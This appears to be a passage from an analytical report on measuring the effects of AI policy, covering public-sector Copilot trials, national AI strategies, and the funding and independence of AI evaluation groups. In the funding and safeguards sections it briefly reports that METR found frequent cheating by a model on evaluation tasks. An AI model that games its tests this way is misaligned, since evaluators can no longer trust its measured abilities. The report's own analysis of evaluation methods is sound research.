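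### Crediting an outcome to a strategy

Suppose a government gives some of its councils an AI tool to speed up planning decisions, and records the average time taken by councils with and without the tool.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Councils with the tool | 12 weeks | 9 weeks | −3 |
| Councils without it | 13 weeks | 11 weeks | −2 |

The best estimate is that the tool saved one week. The councils that used it became three weeks faster, but the other councils also became two weeks faster without it. Comparing the two groups only after the change would give an estimate of two weeks, because the councils with the tool were already a week ahead. Researchers therefore need a baseline, meaning a measurement from before the change, and a comparison with people or places that the change did not reach.

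Even the one-week estimate is valid only if both groups would have improved equally without the tool. If the councils that volunteered for the tool were also hiring more planners, the estimate will include the effect of the new staff. Allocating the tool by lottery largely removes this problem.

Researchers should also choose their indicators in advance. If a programme that has no effect is tested on 20 independent indicators, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, there is a 64% chance that at least one will show a "significant" effect. A minister who picks the indicator afterwards could present that chance result as evidence of success.

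### Choosing indicators for Brazil's strategy

Many national strategies have no indicators. In *Identifying relevant indicators for monitoring a National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, Pelissari, Suyama and colleagues (2025) looked for indicators that Brazil could use. They had recently advised on the revision of Brazil's strategy.

One study compared 13 countries, starting with 56 indicators from a Brazilian research centre linked to the science ministry. South Africa had no AI strategy. Of the other 12 countries, only Germany, Argentina, Canada, South Korea and Mexico used indicators systematically. Britain planned to define some later. Argentina's strategy had more than 70 indicators but did not name the data sources, so it was unclear whether they could be calculated.

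The researchers then counted how many of the strategies used each of the 56 measures. They kept the nine most common, including the number of AI researchers, total AI patents and the share of companies using AI. They added 21 from other countries' strategies, many about investment and computing centres, which the original list had left out.

This method finds indicators that other governments consider worth counting and makes international comparison easier. But an indicator's popularity in other countries' strategies is a poor test of whether it fits Brazil's goals. The researchers classed indicators of AI use in agriculture, health and public security as irrelevant because the other strategies rarely included them. Most of the final 30 indicators count inputs and outputs, such as research spending, training centres and scholarships, and none measures whether a public service became faster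 or more accurate.

Finally, the researchers matched the 30 indicators to the nine themes of Brazil's strategy. They recorded only whether an indicator was relevant to a theme, because checking every indicator against every action by hand would have taken too long. Three indicators fitted no theme: revenue from AI products, the number of young research groups and the number of large computing centres. Pelissari and colleagues call these blind spots in the strategy.

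The public security theme had only one indicator, "ethical pillars in AI", which would not show whether AI had reduced crime or led to wrongful arrests. (The paper's text gives the public sector as the theme with one indicator, but its tables list three indicators for that theme.) The strategy also did not originally assign its roughly 50 actions to particular bodies. Brazil would still have to set a starting value and a target for each indicator before anyone could use the list to judge progress.

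### "Measuring up" and claims about productivity

The British government estimates that digital technology could bring the public sector up to £45 billion a year in savings and productivity benefits. In May 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute published a briefing by Sumedha Deshmukh and Matt Davies on the evidence behind such claims. They reviewed studies and estimates of AI's effect on public sector productivity, including work by government, industry and other researchers. Their colleague Imogen Parker summarised the results in an article with the same title (Parker, 2026, *Measuring up*).

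Productivity is the amount of output for each unit of input. A company can measure its output by its sales, but most public services have no price. Statisticians therefore count things like knee operations and adjust for quality, such as how well patients recover.

Saving time does not necessarily raise productivity in this sense. A tool that saves an official 26 minutes of a seven-and-a-half-hour day frees about 6% of the day. If the official uses that time to decide more cases to the same standard, output rises by about 6%. If the official takes a longer break instead, output stays the same and the department still pays for the software. The official may be happier, which could help the department keep staff, but that is a separate benefit.

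The institute found that most studies measure time or cost savings but not what those savings lead to. In its own small study of social workers who used AI to transcribe meetings, the social workers thought that less paperwork could give them more time with people, but some managers implied that they might increase caseloads instead. Higher caseloads would look like higher productivity at first, but could later reduce it if stressed staff left or the quality of care fell.

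Studies also tend to leave out costs, such as training, checking the AI's work and paying for the software over its lifetime. *Public sector AI productivity claims 'require more robust evidence'* (Markson, 2026) reports that they rarely account for what else the money could have bought. Pilots are rarely followed up, so little is known about whether savings last once the novelty wears off.

AI companies influence the evidence by funding studies, supplying the tools or publishing their own results. Parker says they too often assess their own work. This is a reason to examine the methods of a company's study more closely, but it doesn't make the result wrong. Governments also use some of the weakest methods in the briefing.

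One of these is asking an AI model which jobs AI can do. The Ada Lovelace Institute objects that this is circular, because the model is judging its own abilities (Digital Watch, *AI productivity claims need stronger scrutiny according to Ada Lovelace Institute's findings*). *Beyond Automation* (Ledingham, Hollins and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to estimate how exposed 1,542,411 civil service tasks were to AI, working from adverts for 193,497 vacancies. People could not have scored that many tasks by hand, but they could score a sample and try AI on some of the work. Without such checks, if the model overestimates what AI can do, the same error will be repeated across the whole civil service.

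The briefing recommends that researchers publish ranges instead of single headline numbers, measure service quality and errors as well as time, and check people's estimates against observation. It also warns against assuming that a result from one organisation will hold in another. These standards are sensible, but an evaluation that met all of them would be slow, and departments are buying AI now. On 26 May, two weeks after the briefing, a minister again cited the £45 billion in a parliamentary answer (Parallel Parliament, *Public Sector*, 2026). She attributed "up to" £36 billion of it to simplifying and automating delivery, a figure with no lower bound.

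### Three evaluations of the same software

The British government has used several methods to test Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into programs such as Word, Outlook and Teams. From October to December 2024, 12 public organisations tried it with 20,000 staff, and the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reported an average saving of 26 minutes a day. The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) found no robust evidence that the time saved was raising productivity. The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) put the saving at 19 minutes.

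| | Government Digital Service | Business and Trade | Work and Pensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licences | 20,000 | 1,000 | 3,549 |
| Replies | 7,115 | 300 | 1,716 users and 2,535 non-users |
| Method | Users estimated their average daily saving | Users kept a diary of tasks for a week | Users and non-users reported on eight kinds of task |
| Outcomes for non-users | None | Only in a few interviews and observed tasks | Yes |

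Both departments were among the 12 organisations, so the three trials are not independent, and some of the same people may appear in more than one row.

#### The 26 minutes

The Government Digital Service asked users near the end of the trial how much time Copilot saved them on an average day. The answers ran from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". Analysts took the middle of each range, counted the top one as 60 minutes and averaged the results. The average was 26 minutes a day, which adds up to about 13 working days a year.

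The scale had no option for respondents to say that Copilot had slowed them down, and few people can accurately estimate how long their work would have taken without a tool.

The people who replied may also have been unusually keen users. Only 2% of them said they had not used Copilot, while Microsoft's records show that about 20% of licence holders did not use it in a typical month. The measures differ slightly, but the gap is large. If everyone who did not reply had saved nothing, the average for all 20,000 would be about 9 minutes. That assumption is extreme, and the true average could be well above 9 minutes, but it can't be determined from the survey.

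The report warns that the savings are self-reported and that the trial could not establish how people spent the time they saved. Ministers were less cautious, saying in a written statement to UK Parliament (2025) that the experiment had used "a robust methodology".

#### Diaries and observed tasks

The Department for Business and Trade asked its Copilot licence holders to write down each task they did with Copilot in one week, how long it took, and how long it would have taken without Copilot. The department counted the time as a loss if someone discarded Copilot's work or did a task only because they had Copilot, a correction that was not possible in the larger survey. For example, a half-hour task that would otherwise have taken two hours counts as a saving of an hour and a half, but if the user discards the result, it counts as a loss of half an hour.

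| Task | Average hours saved | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting documents | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Summarising meetings | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Data analysis | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Presentations | 0.8 | 0 |
| Generating images | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Scheduling | 0 | −0.6 |

The correction is a little harsh, because a task that someone would not otherwise have done, such as writing up a meeting, can still be useful.

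The department does not give a daily total, but its figures allow us to calculate one. Multiplying the corrected saving for each kind of task by the number of times people did it gives roughly 610 hours for the 300 diaries. That is about 25 minutes per person per working day, almost the same as the other survey's 26. Without the correction it would be about 55 minutes. The department warns against comparing its results with those of other departments, and the close match may be partly luck. Still, the two evaluations seem to give similar estimates of how much time users thought they had saved.

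They differ because the Department for Business and Trade also asked whether the saved time had raised productivity. Its evidence was thin. It interviewed 13 users, some of whom had used the time for more strategic work and others for training or a lunchtime walk. Six colleagues without Copilot had not noticed an improvement in their teams, but a 5% rise in one person's output would be hard to notice. According to the report, productivity was not a key aim and the department collected limited data on it. The evaluation therefore did not show that Copilot had no effect on productivity, although a reader might assume this from the finding alone.

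The department also watched 11 people do set tasks, some with Copilot and some without. An analyst who did not know which was which marked the work out of five for accuracy.

| Task | Time with Copilot | Time without | Accuracy with | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 12:37 | 41:34 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Writing an email | 7:30 | 7:43 | 4.3 | 4 |
| Data analysis in Excel | 25:01 | 20:33 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
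| PowerPoint slide | 10:47 | 18:30 | 1.5 | 5 |

With two or three people in each group, one slow reader could account for much of the difference in the first row. The last two rows show problems that asking people about time can miss. Copilot users made their slides almost eight minutes faster but got much more wrong. In data analysis they were slower and less accurate, although people keeping diaries had reported saving time on it.

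#### A comparison with non-users

The Department for Work and Pensions had the strongest design in some respects. It wrote down its analysis plan before collecting data and adjusted its statistics because it was running 11 tests. It also surveyed staff without Copilot and allowed for differences in grade, age, job type and enthusiasm for AI.

Its figure of 19 minutes is an average over eight kinds of task, so it isn't directly comparable to the earlier figure of 26 minutes. It can't be a total for the day, because the same analysis found savings of 26 minutes on searching for information and 25 minutes on email. Someone who saved 19 minutes on each of the eight kinds of task would save about two and a half hours a day, but only 30% of users said that Copilot saved them more than one hour.

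The most likely explanations are that people are bad at estimating how long they spend on tasks, or that users and non-users differed in ways the survey did not capture. Licences went to people who asked first or were nominated by managers and peers. The department also had no baseline, so it could compare the two groups only after one had received the tool. It acknowledges these limits.

The trial also gave Copilot only to central office staff, not to people in Jobcentres, many of whom handle claims and appointments that the department could count.

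#### A better test

The Department for Business and Trade gave about 30% of its Copilot licences to randomly chosen staff, to make the group more representative. It could have made this an experiment by randomly choosing a second group to go without Copilot and comparing the two groups' work. Instead, it asked only licence holders to keep diaries, and the randomly chosen ones were about half as likely as volunteers to return them.

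AISI has designed a randomised trial of this kind, in which people do work tasks that need no specialist knowledge. Such a trial can show whether AI makes people faster at those tasks, but not whether a department then serves the public better. To test that, a department could randomly choose which teams get the software first, then compare all the teams' backlogs, error rates and complaints over a year. Making some teams wait would have little downside if the department already planned to introduce the software in stages.

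In September 2025, the Department for Business and Trade was still studying whether Copilot was good value for money, according to *Discover DBT's M365 Copilot evaluation report* (Thomas and Woolgar, 2025).

### Britain's report on its own plan

The Copilot trials at least tried to measure results. The government's report on its whole AI strategy is mostly about outputs. The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026) progress report describes the work behind the 38 actions, out of 50, that ministers count as met. The prime minister's own data science team built the dashboard that tracks them, according to The Stack's *Gov AI action plan turns one, what have they done so far?*

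Much of the progress consists of programmes launched, money committed and sites designated. Ministers had named five AI Growth Zones, areas where data centres get help with planning permission and electricity, and the report credits the zones with £28.2 billion in investment and more than 15,000 jobs. It also says the zones have yet to move "from designation to delivery". The accompanying UK government fact sheet puts investment "pledged" since January 2025 at £68 billion. The pledges don't show how much has been spent or whether companies would have invested less without the plan.

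On skills, the government and its industry partners had delivered over a million AI courses towards a goal of training 10 million workers. The number of courses does not show how many people were trained or what they learned. If each person took two courses, the programme would have reached about half a million people.

The report's clearest result in public services is that AI now assists with a third of the chest X-rays in England's health service, or 2.4 million scans. That goes further than a launch, but the report gives no figures for earlier diagnoses or fewer missed cancers, the outcomes that matter to patients. The money came from the AI Diagnostic Fund, which the previous government announced in June 2023, a year and a half before the plan. The plan may have sped up the work, but it can't account for all of it.

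Computing power has a proper baseline and target, so anyone can check progress. Capacity rose from 2 exaFLOPs in 2024 to 21 in 2025 (an exaFLOP is a billion billion operations a second), and the target for 2030 is 420. But most of the increase came from Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol that the previous government announced in 2023. Computing power is also an input to research, so its value depends on what researchers do with it.

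One item would make a good test of outcomes. The government wants an AI tool to halve the time councils take to decide the simplest planning applications, with regional trials before a national rollout in 2027. If the government publishes decision times from before and after the trials, for councils with and without the tool, outsiders could do the calculation in the first table of this section.

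Outside responses to the progress report have mostly been commentary. Li's *The AI Action Plan and Britain's Narrowing Path for Sustained Growth* asks whether Britain is any closer to real economic gains, and the law firm Lewis Silkin looked at the actions on regulation. Neither checks all 50 actions against independent evidence, which is what Stanford's tracker did for President Biden's order.

### What official auditors can add

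Public audit bodies are better placed than think tanks to do this work because they have legal rights to see the records of the bodies they audit. Britain's National Audit Office (NAO), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) and the European Court of Auditors all have such rights. In *Use of artificial intelligence in government* (2024), the NAO surveyed 87 public bodies and found that 32 had deployed AI. Stanford's researchers had to search agencies' websites for AI inventories, so when they found none, they could not tell whether the agency used no AI or had not published its inventory.

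Access does not guarantee good data. In *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), the GAO found that the number of generative AI uses reported by 11 agencies had risen from 32 to 282 in a year. The numbers came from the agencies' own inventories, and in 2023 the GAO had found gaps or errors in most of the inventories it examined, so some of the rise could reflect better reporting. The count is also little evidence of whether these uses help anyone.

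In May 2024, the European Court of Auditors reviewed the EU's whole AI strategy, which aimed for €20 billion a year in public and private AI investment during the 2020s. The auditors called the investment targets vague and outdated, and criticised the European Commission for not properly monitoring what its spending achieved. The findings predate the Commission's new plan, but Pelissari and colleagues found the same problem in most of the strategies they read.

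If nobody recorded a baseline, an auditor can't recreate it three years later, but departments often hold useful records that they collected for other reasons. The NAO could ask a department which teams received Copilot and when, then compare those teams' case records from before and after. An outside researcher would need the department's permission to do the same.

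## Who pays, who does the work, and how independent it is

Unlike public auditors, think tanks and charities have to raise their own money. The six organisations in the table get most of theirs from charitable foundations and a few very rich people. The largest donor in the field is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Most of the money it gives away comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna.

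| Organisation | Latest known money | Main known sources |
|---|---|---|
| CSET | At least $2.4 million in gifts, 2025 | Craig Falls and Google.org, over $1 million each |
| Ada Lovelace Institute | £2.9 million spent, 2025 | Nuffield Foundation |
| CAIDP | $924,000 income, $552,000 spent, 2024 | Foundations and individuals |
| GovAI | $11.9 million spent, 2025 | Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Longview Philanthropy |
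| Epoch AI | $26.7 million in listed donations, January to October 2026 | Coefficient Giving |
| METR | About $17 million, announced in 2024 and spread over several years | The Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED |

The rows give only a rough idea of relative size, because they mix income with spending and Epoch's total includes a very large grant that will probably last for years.

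### Where the money comes from

CSET began with a single grant of $55 million over five years, which Open Philanthropy recommended in January 2019, according to the foundation's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. The grant was large by the foundation's own standards. Open Philanthropy added $8 million in January 2021 and $38.9 million that August, for a total of about $102 million. According to an article on CSET's website, the money was expected to last through 2025.

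The grant page also listed reservations, including that the case for the grant depended heavily on CSET's first director, Jason Matheny, a former head of the US intelligence community's research agency. The foundation would reconsider its support if he left. He left for the White House in early 2021, and the foundation awarded the $38.9 million a few months later, so it evidently decided that CSET could manage without him.

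Coefficient Giving is not on CSET's list of donors for 2025, which gives ranges instead of exact amounts. The Hewlett Foundation and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, each gave between $100,000 and $1 million. Apple and the defence contractor Leidos each gave between $15,000 and $100,000, and Nvidia gave less than $15,000. The minimums for all donors add up to $2.4 million, but the total could be much higher because the top range has no upper limit. The Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* lists a three-year grant of $3 million in 2022 for CSET's work on cybersecurity. In October 2024, the foundation gave the centre $275,000 for one year.

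Epoch AI publishes exact amounts for donations of $70,000 or more. Based on the figures in Epoch AI's *Funders*, Coefficient Giving has provided $47.8 million, or 96%, of the $50.1 million in donations with a stated amount. Nearly half of Coefficient Giving's money came in one grant in October 2026. Its share of Epoch's total income is lower because Epoch also earns money from contracts, whose value it doesn't publish.

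The Ada Lovelace Institute depended more on its parent, the Nuffield Foundation, in 2025 than in 2024. Outside grants to the institute fell from £1.86 million to £0.38 million, according to the foundation's accounts. The foundation's own money covered 76% of the institute's spending in 2025, up from half. The institute averaged 26 staff and ended the year with £1.5 million set aside for it, about six months' spending. The foundation has a £535 million endowment and has committed to the institute until 2029, so a bad year for outside grants is much less dangerous than it would be for a stand-alone charity.

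CAIDP has far less money. According to its 2024 tax filing, as reproduced by the data site Siviq, its income rose 29% and its spending rose 35% in a year. If CAIDP spent its entire 2024 budget on an index the size of the 2026 edition, it would have about $6,000 for each of the 90 countries, so it can produce an index of that size only with volunteers. CAIDP lists the Omidyar Network, Craig Newmark Philanthropies, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, many individuals and two anonymous donors among its funders, but gives no amounts.

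### What evaluations cost

Running a model through a benchmark is fairly cheap. Researchers led from Princeton University spent about $40,000 on 21,730 test runs covering nine models and nine benchmarks, or less than $2 per run (*Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, 2025).

Human work costs far more. For HCAST, the largest source of tasks in its original suite, METR collected 563 timed human attempts, which took more than 1,500 hours. At an assumed $100 an hour, that is $150,000. Timing four people on each of 50 week-long work tasks would take 8,000 hours and cost $800,000, not counting the cost of writing the tasks. As models improve, measuring them requires longer tasks, so the cost of measurement rises even if the price of running the models falls.

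METR also has to compete with AI developers on pay because, as its founder Elizabeth Barnes explains in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, judging developers' safety arguments requires people who might otherwise work for them. It seems to be managing, as its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes hiring from leading PhD programmes and turning contractors into full-time staff, thanks partly to generous donors.

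The UK AI Security Institute has reported a budget of £66 million a year, about 23 times what Nuffield's accounts show for the Ada Lovelace Institute and roughly seven times what GovAI spent. By Epoch AI's estimate, Anthropic spends more than £66 million on computing every day. No donor or government is likely to match that spending, so outside groups have to choose a few questions to work on.

### How money can influence the evidence

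Donors mainly influence which questions get asked. Open Philanthropy gave CSET $55 million because it wanted better advice for American security officials, who it thought cared too much about technological superiority and too little about accidents. It also worried that CSET might draw regulators' attention to AI too early. The grant page lists no conclusions that CSET must reach, but a donor with different worries might have funded a centre for AI and wages instead. In March 2026, Coefficient Giving gave Epoch AI $2.74 million to track data centres. Even if the resulting data are accurate, the public may end up knowing much more about data centres than about subjects with no such donor.

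Company funding raises the same problem more sharply. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank et al., 2025) argues for making countries' AI rules more consistent. Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, paid for the report, and two Microsoft employees were on its advisory group. Companies that operate worldwide would save money if the rules matched, though their smaller competitors might too. The report also recommends certification and assurance, and one of its four authors worked for Armilla AI, which sells assurance services. The report declares that its authors have no conflicts of interest. That is hard to accept in that author's case, but the report does name his employer and the report's funder, so readers can judge for themselves.

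CSET has comparable ties on a smaller scale. It advises American military leaders on adopting AI, and its donors include Leidos and Forterra, a maker of self-driving military vehicles. Its research on Chinese defence contracts informed congressional oversight of chip exports to China, a large market that Nvidia wants to keep. Nvidia gave CSET less than $15,000, which is too little to buy much influence, and the findings hardly helped the company's case for selling there. Google.org's gift of more than $1 million deserves more attention.

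Free access can also create a sense of obligation. METR has accepted no funding from AI companies, but it makes "significant" use of free tokens, which several companies have provided so that it can use their models for general research as well as formal evaluations. If a company withdrew the free tokens, METR could buy ordinary access, but not early access to unreleased models. An evaluator in that position might soften a finding to protect the relationship. METR's report of frequent cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that it hasn't done so in any obvious way, although outsiders couldn't tell if it had left a finding out.

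Staff also move between a small group of organisations. GovAI trains people who go on to work at AI companies, and it advises the same companies on safety. Its director of policy and research was a vice-chair in drafting the EU's code of practice for them. Helen Toner worked for Open Philanthropy before it funded CSET, which she now runs. She and Tasha McCauley, who both sit on GovAI's board, were also on the OpenAI board that briefly removed Sam Altman as chief executive in 2023. Some readers will suspect GovAI of being too close to AI companies, and others will suspect it of being hostile to OpenAI.

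These moves help because someone who has trained a frontier model knows what to ask about one. But a researcher who hopes to work for a developer has a reason to soften criticism of it. People who have shared employers and funders may also share assumptions that none of them notices, which are harder to guard against than bribery.

An organisation that refuses money from AI companies can still take it from people who own part of one. When Anthropic announced its first large funding round in 2021, it named Moskovitz, Schmidt and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, among the investors. All three have since supported organisations in the table, directly or through foundations. Tallinn gave Epoch AI $600,000 in 2025 and is the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Moskovitz has said he moved his stake into a non-profit vehicle. All three were worried about AI's risks or interested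 in its security before they funded this work, so the investments probably don't explain their giving. But the investments mean that some donors could profit if governments regulated Anthropic's competitors more strictly than Anthropic.

### The FrontierMath dispute

The best-documented conflict over funding concerns Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath. Epoch published the benchmark in November 2024 without saying that OpenAI had paid for it. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had scored about 25%, compared with around 2% for earlier models. Epoch added an acknowledgement of OpenAI's support to its paper at about the same time.

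In January 2025, a contractor who had worked on the benchmark complained on the forum LessWrong that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's role. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions. TechCrunch reported that some contributors were unsure whether they would have taken part if they had known.

Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, replied that Epoch had made a mistake. The contract had barred Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the time o3 launched, and he said Epoch should have pushed harder for the right to tell contributors. He also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the problems, and that Epoch was holding some back as a check.

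No one has shown that OpenAI trained on the problems, and paying for a benchmark is not improper in itself. But the secrecy did harm, because mathematicians could not decide whether they wanted to work for OpenAI, and readers of the original paper could not take OpenAI's interest into account. The verbal promise was also weak protection, because an outsider cannot enforce it.

Epoch has since committed to disclosing industry sponsorship and agreements that give companies access to data. When choosing partners, it considers whether it will have full editorial control over anything published. It still works for OpenAI, which is listed as a partner in two FrontierMath projects in 2026, including the audit of the benchmark's errors. Coefficient Giving paid $70,000 towards improving the benchmark in 2025, and Schmidt Sciences funded a pilot of a new set of unsolved problems. Epoch's commitment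 to disclosure meets the main complaint, which was about secrecy. The bigger remaining weakness is that OpenAI has seen problems that its competitors haven't.

### Donor-funded staff in government

Donors can also pay for staff in government. In October 2023, Politico reported in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that Open Philanthropy was funding the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which pays the salaries of fellows working on AI in congressional offices and federal departments. Critics told Politico that the fellows would draw attention towards speculative catastrophes and away from present harms such as bias. They also feared that the fellows would favour licensing rules that suited the leading developers.

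Open Philanthropy emphasised that Horizon was separate from it, and Horizon says that its funders have no part in selecting or placing fellows. This answers the charge that a donor gives the fellows orders, but it doesn't fully answer the charge about selection. A programme that recruits people interested in advanced AI will tend to find people who think it is important, whoever makes the choice.

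The American Association for the Advancement of Science has used this arrangement to place scientists in Congress since 1973, and many offices could not otherwise afford a specialist. AI companies use it too. In December 2023, Politico reported that Google, Microsoft and others were helping to pay for a group of the association's AI fellows in the Senate. A legislator who objects to one source of fellows should therefore ask the same questions about the other. Publishing each fellow's funder and placement would let outsiders check whether a fellow had worked on a bill that affected the funder.

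GovAI does something similar in Britain. It has lent visiting researchers, part-time or full-time, to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and to the OECD. It also trained 81 people in three-month fellowships in 2025, more than twice as many as in 2024, and received 18,000 applications. About 60% of its alumni have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after their fellowship. Its donors therefore influence who enters the field as well as what the field studies.

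### How much technology companies give to think tanks

No public dataset gives a reliable total for technology companies' funding of think tanks. The most thorough survey of American think tanks is the Quincy Institute's Think Tank Funding Tracker, which covers 50 of the largest. It counts money from foreign governments, the US government and defence contractors, but does not treat technology companies as a separate group. Its 2025 report found that only nine of the 50 were fully transparent and 18 disclosed no donors, so any count of technology money would have to leave out more than a third of the sample. Those that do disclose often report amounts in ranges, as CSET does.

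A dispute at New America, a Washington think tank, shows why funding totals matter. In 2017, Barry Lynn, who ran its research on monopolies, published a statement welcoming a European fine against Google. The New York Times reported that Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company, had expressed displeasure and that New America soon told Lynn and his team to leave. Google, Schmidt and his family's foundation had given the think tank more than $21 million since 1999. Google and New America's president, Anne-Marie Slaughter, denied that the company had influenced the decision. Slaughter said Lynn had failed to work openly with colleagues.

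Outsiders can't prove what motivated her. But an organisation that loses a major donor may have to lay off staff, so its managers have a reason to avoid offending a major donor even if nobody threatens them. The same applies to a charity that depends on one foundation.

### Safeguards

| Safeguard | Who uses it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Endowment behind the budget | Ada Lovelace Institute | The current commitment ends in 2029 |
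| No money from AI companies | METR | Companies still provide free use of their models |
| Donors' names with exact amounts | Epoch AI | No amounts for contracts |
| Donors' names with ranges | CSET | The largest gifts have no upper limit |
| Main donors' names only | CAIDP, GovAI, METR | Readers can't see who matters most |
| Open data or published answers | CAIDP, CSET, Epoch AI, METR in part | Cannot reveal questions nobody asked |

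METR's rule on company money is the strictest of those described here. It also refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies, and it discloses conflicts it can't remove. It does accept government money, including support from the AI Security Institute and a contract with the EU's AI Office. That would matter for its independence if it were asked to judge either body's work.

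An endowment protects an organisation from having to please several donors each year, but leaves it dependent on a single donor. Endowments also hold investments. The Nuffield Foundation had £428 million in listed shares at the end of 2025, and a global portfolio of that size probably includes large technology companies. Epoch AI invests part of its money in AI and semiconductor shares so that it will have more to spend if AI becomes more important, but this gives it a financial interest in the growth it forecasts. A broad fund that excluded the companies Epoch studies would be easier to defend.

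Open data is the most useful of these safeguards because it works even when the researchers have a conflict of interest. ErnestScribbler could recalculate METR's trend without knowing who METR's donors were, anyone can add up CAIDP's published answers, and readers can check Epoch's compute estimates against the sources it cites. But openness has practical limits, since METR has to keep many of its tasks private to prevent leaks.

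Researchers can also pre-register their work, which means publishing their methods before they see the results. The Department for Work and Pensions wrote its analysis plan before collecting data on Copilot. Trackers could easily do more of this, for example by deciding on the tasks, the number of attempts and how to count cheating before they test a new model. This matters for models like GPT-5.6 Sol, whose time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted cheating.

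### Lawsuits and cuts

A small group can still face legal costs even if it is financially independent. In 2025, while defending itself against a lawsuit by Elon Musk, OpenAI sent subpoenas to at least seven non-profit groups that had criticised it, according to NBC News. They included the Future of Life Institute, the watchdog The Midas Project and Encode, which campaigns on AI policy. Musk was trying to stop OpenAI from restructuring as a more conventional company, a change several of the groups also opposed.

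Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company wanted to know who was funding the groups and whether they were coordinating with Musk. Encode had filed a brief in the case supporting Musk's request to block OpenAI's restructuring. Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said that Musk had not funded the group and that the subpoena also asked for its private communications about California's SB 53. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, publicly criticised the company's conduct.

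It is normal in a lawsuit to ask whether an opponent is secretly paying for briefs. The request for messages about a state bill is much harder to explain as a normal part of a lawsuit. Answering a subpoena costs the same whether or not it is justified. A hundred hours of a lawyer's time at $500 an hour would cost $50,000, about 9% of what CAIDP spent in 2024. None of the publicly named subpoena recipients is in the table at the start of this section, but CAIDP has also criticized OpenAI, asking the Federal Trade Commission to investigate it in 2023.

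Public money can disappear just as suddenly. In March 2025, President Trump ordered the Wilson Center, which Congress had chartered and partly funded, cut to the minimum required by law. It lost most of its staff within weeks, though it still published its audit of Trump's AI plan in 2026. The administration also cancelled more than a thousand National Science Foundation grants in 2025 and proposed cutting the foundation's budget by more than half, but Congress rejected most of that cut. Few of the organisations discussed here rely on the foundation for their core budgets, but it pays for much of the university research they use. It also supported a CSET workshop on open science in 2025.

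### Organisations outside the United States and Britain

All six organisations in the table work mainly from the United States or Britain, near most of the leading developers and the richest donors, but their location also affects what they measure. American and British groups are more likely to notice a model's failure in English than in Hausa, and they know their own countries' agencies better than Kenya's.

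In 2020, a University of Pennsylvania survey counted 11,175 think tanks worldwide, including more than 3,000 in Asia, about 1,200 in Latin America and nearly 700 in sub-Saharan Africa. The count includes many small and state-run bodies, but it suggests that money, computing power and access to models are scarcer than think tanks.

In Africa, volunteers have done some of the most useful measurement work. Masakhane, a network of researchers across the continent, began by building datasets and translation models for African languages, mostly without pay. Some of its members helped create IrokoBench, a benchmark of reasoning, mathematics and general knowledge in up to 17 African languages. Leading models did much worse in these languages than in English, a gap that a tracker relying on English tests would miss.

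But volunteers can't be expected to repeat the work every time a company releases a model. Unpaid work also excludes people who can't afford to do it. CAIDP faces both problems, although its volunteers get training in return.

Paid work of this kind in poorer countries often depends on foreign aid. The Global Center on AI Governance, which produces the Global Index on Responsible AI, is based in South Africa and has had support from Canada's International Development Research Centre. The index used researchers in the countries it covers, which gives it better access to local documents than most indices have. Groups that depend on aid could lose funding for reasons unrelated to AI. The United States closed its main aid agency in 2025, and Britain is cutting aid from 0.5% to 0.3% of national income by 2027.

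Governments play a larger part in Latin America and Asia. Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence, which receives public money, produces a regional AI index with a UN commission. The 2024 edition covered 19 countries. Japan, South Korea, Singapore and India have set up their own AI safety institutes. These bodies can build technical skill and may get access to models that a charity would not. But countries that rely on them still need universities, journalists or charities to audit their AI strategies.

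## How the evidence reaches decisions and how much a decision needs

Research affects policy only if it reaches someone who can act on it. Think tanks and charities reach officials both publicly and privately, and private contact leaves much less evidence of its effects.

### Routes to officials

Testimony is the most visible route. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) lists the witnesses at the US Senate's "Oversight of AI" hearings in 2023 and 2024. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor with a background in the industry, testified at the first. CSET's Helen Toner appeared at a later hearing, "Insiders' Perspectives", so senators probably wanted to hear about her time on OpenAI's board at least as much as CSET's research. Committees choose their witnesses, so an invitation shows that senators know of a group, but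 not that it changed their minds.

Anyone can reply to a public consultation. In one Australian consultation on AI, think tanks, universities and research institutes sent 66 replies, about 15% of the total, while firms sent 106. The figures come from *Lost in Translation* (2025), which compares consultations in three countries and argues that policymakers took up little of what people told them.

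In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) studied 2,664 comments on 40 US proposals and requests for information about AI, using language models to identify the sources each comment cited. In comments of equal length, civil society groups cited 2.3 times as many sources as businesses, and universities 2.4 times as many. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. Preprints, which have not been through peer review, made up 42% of all research citations.

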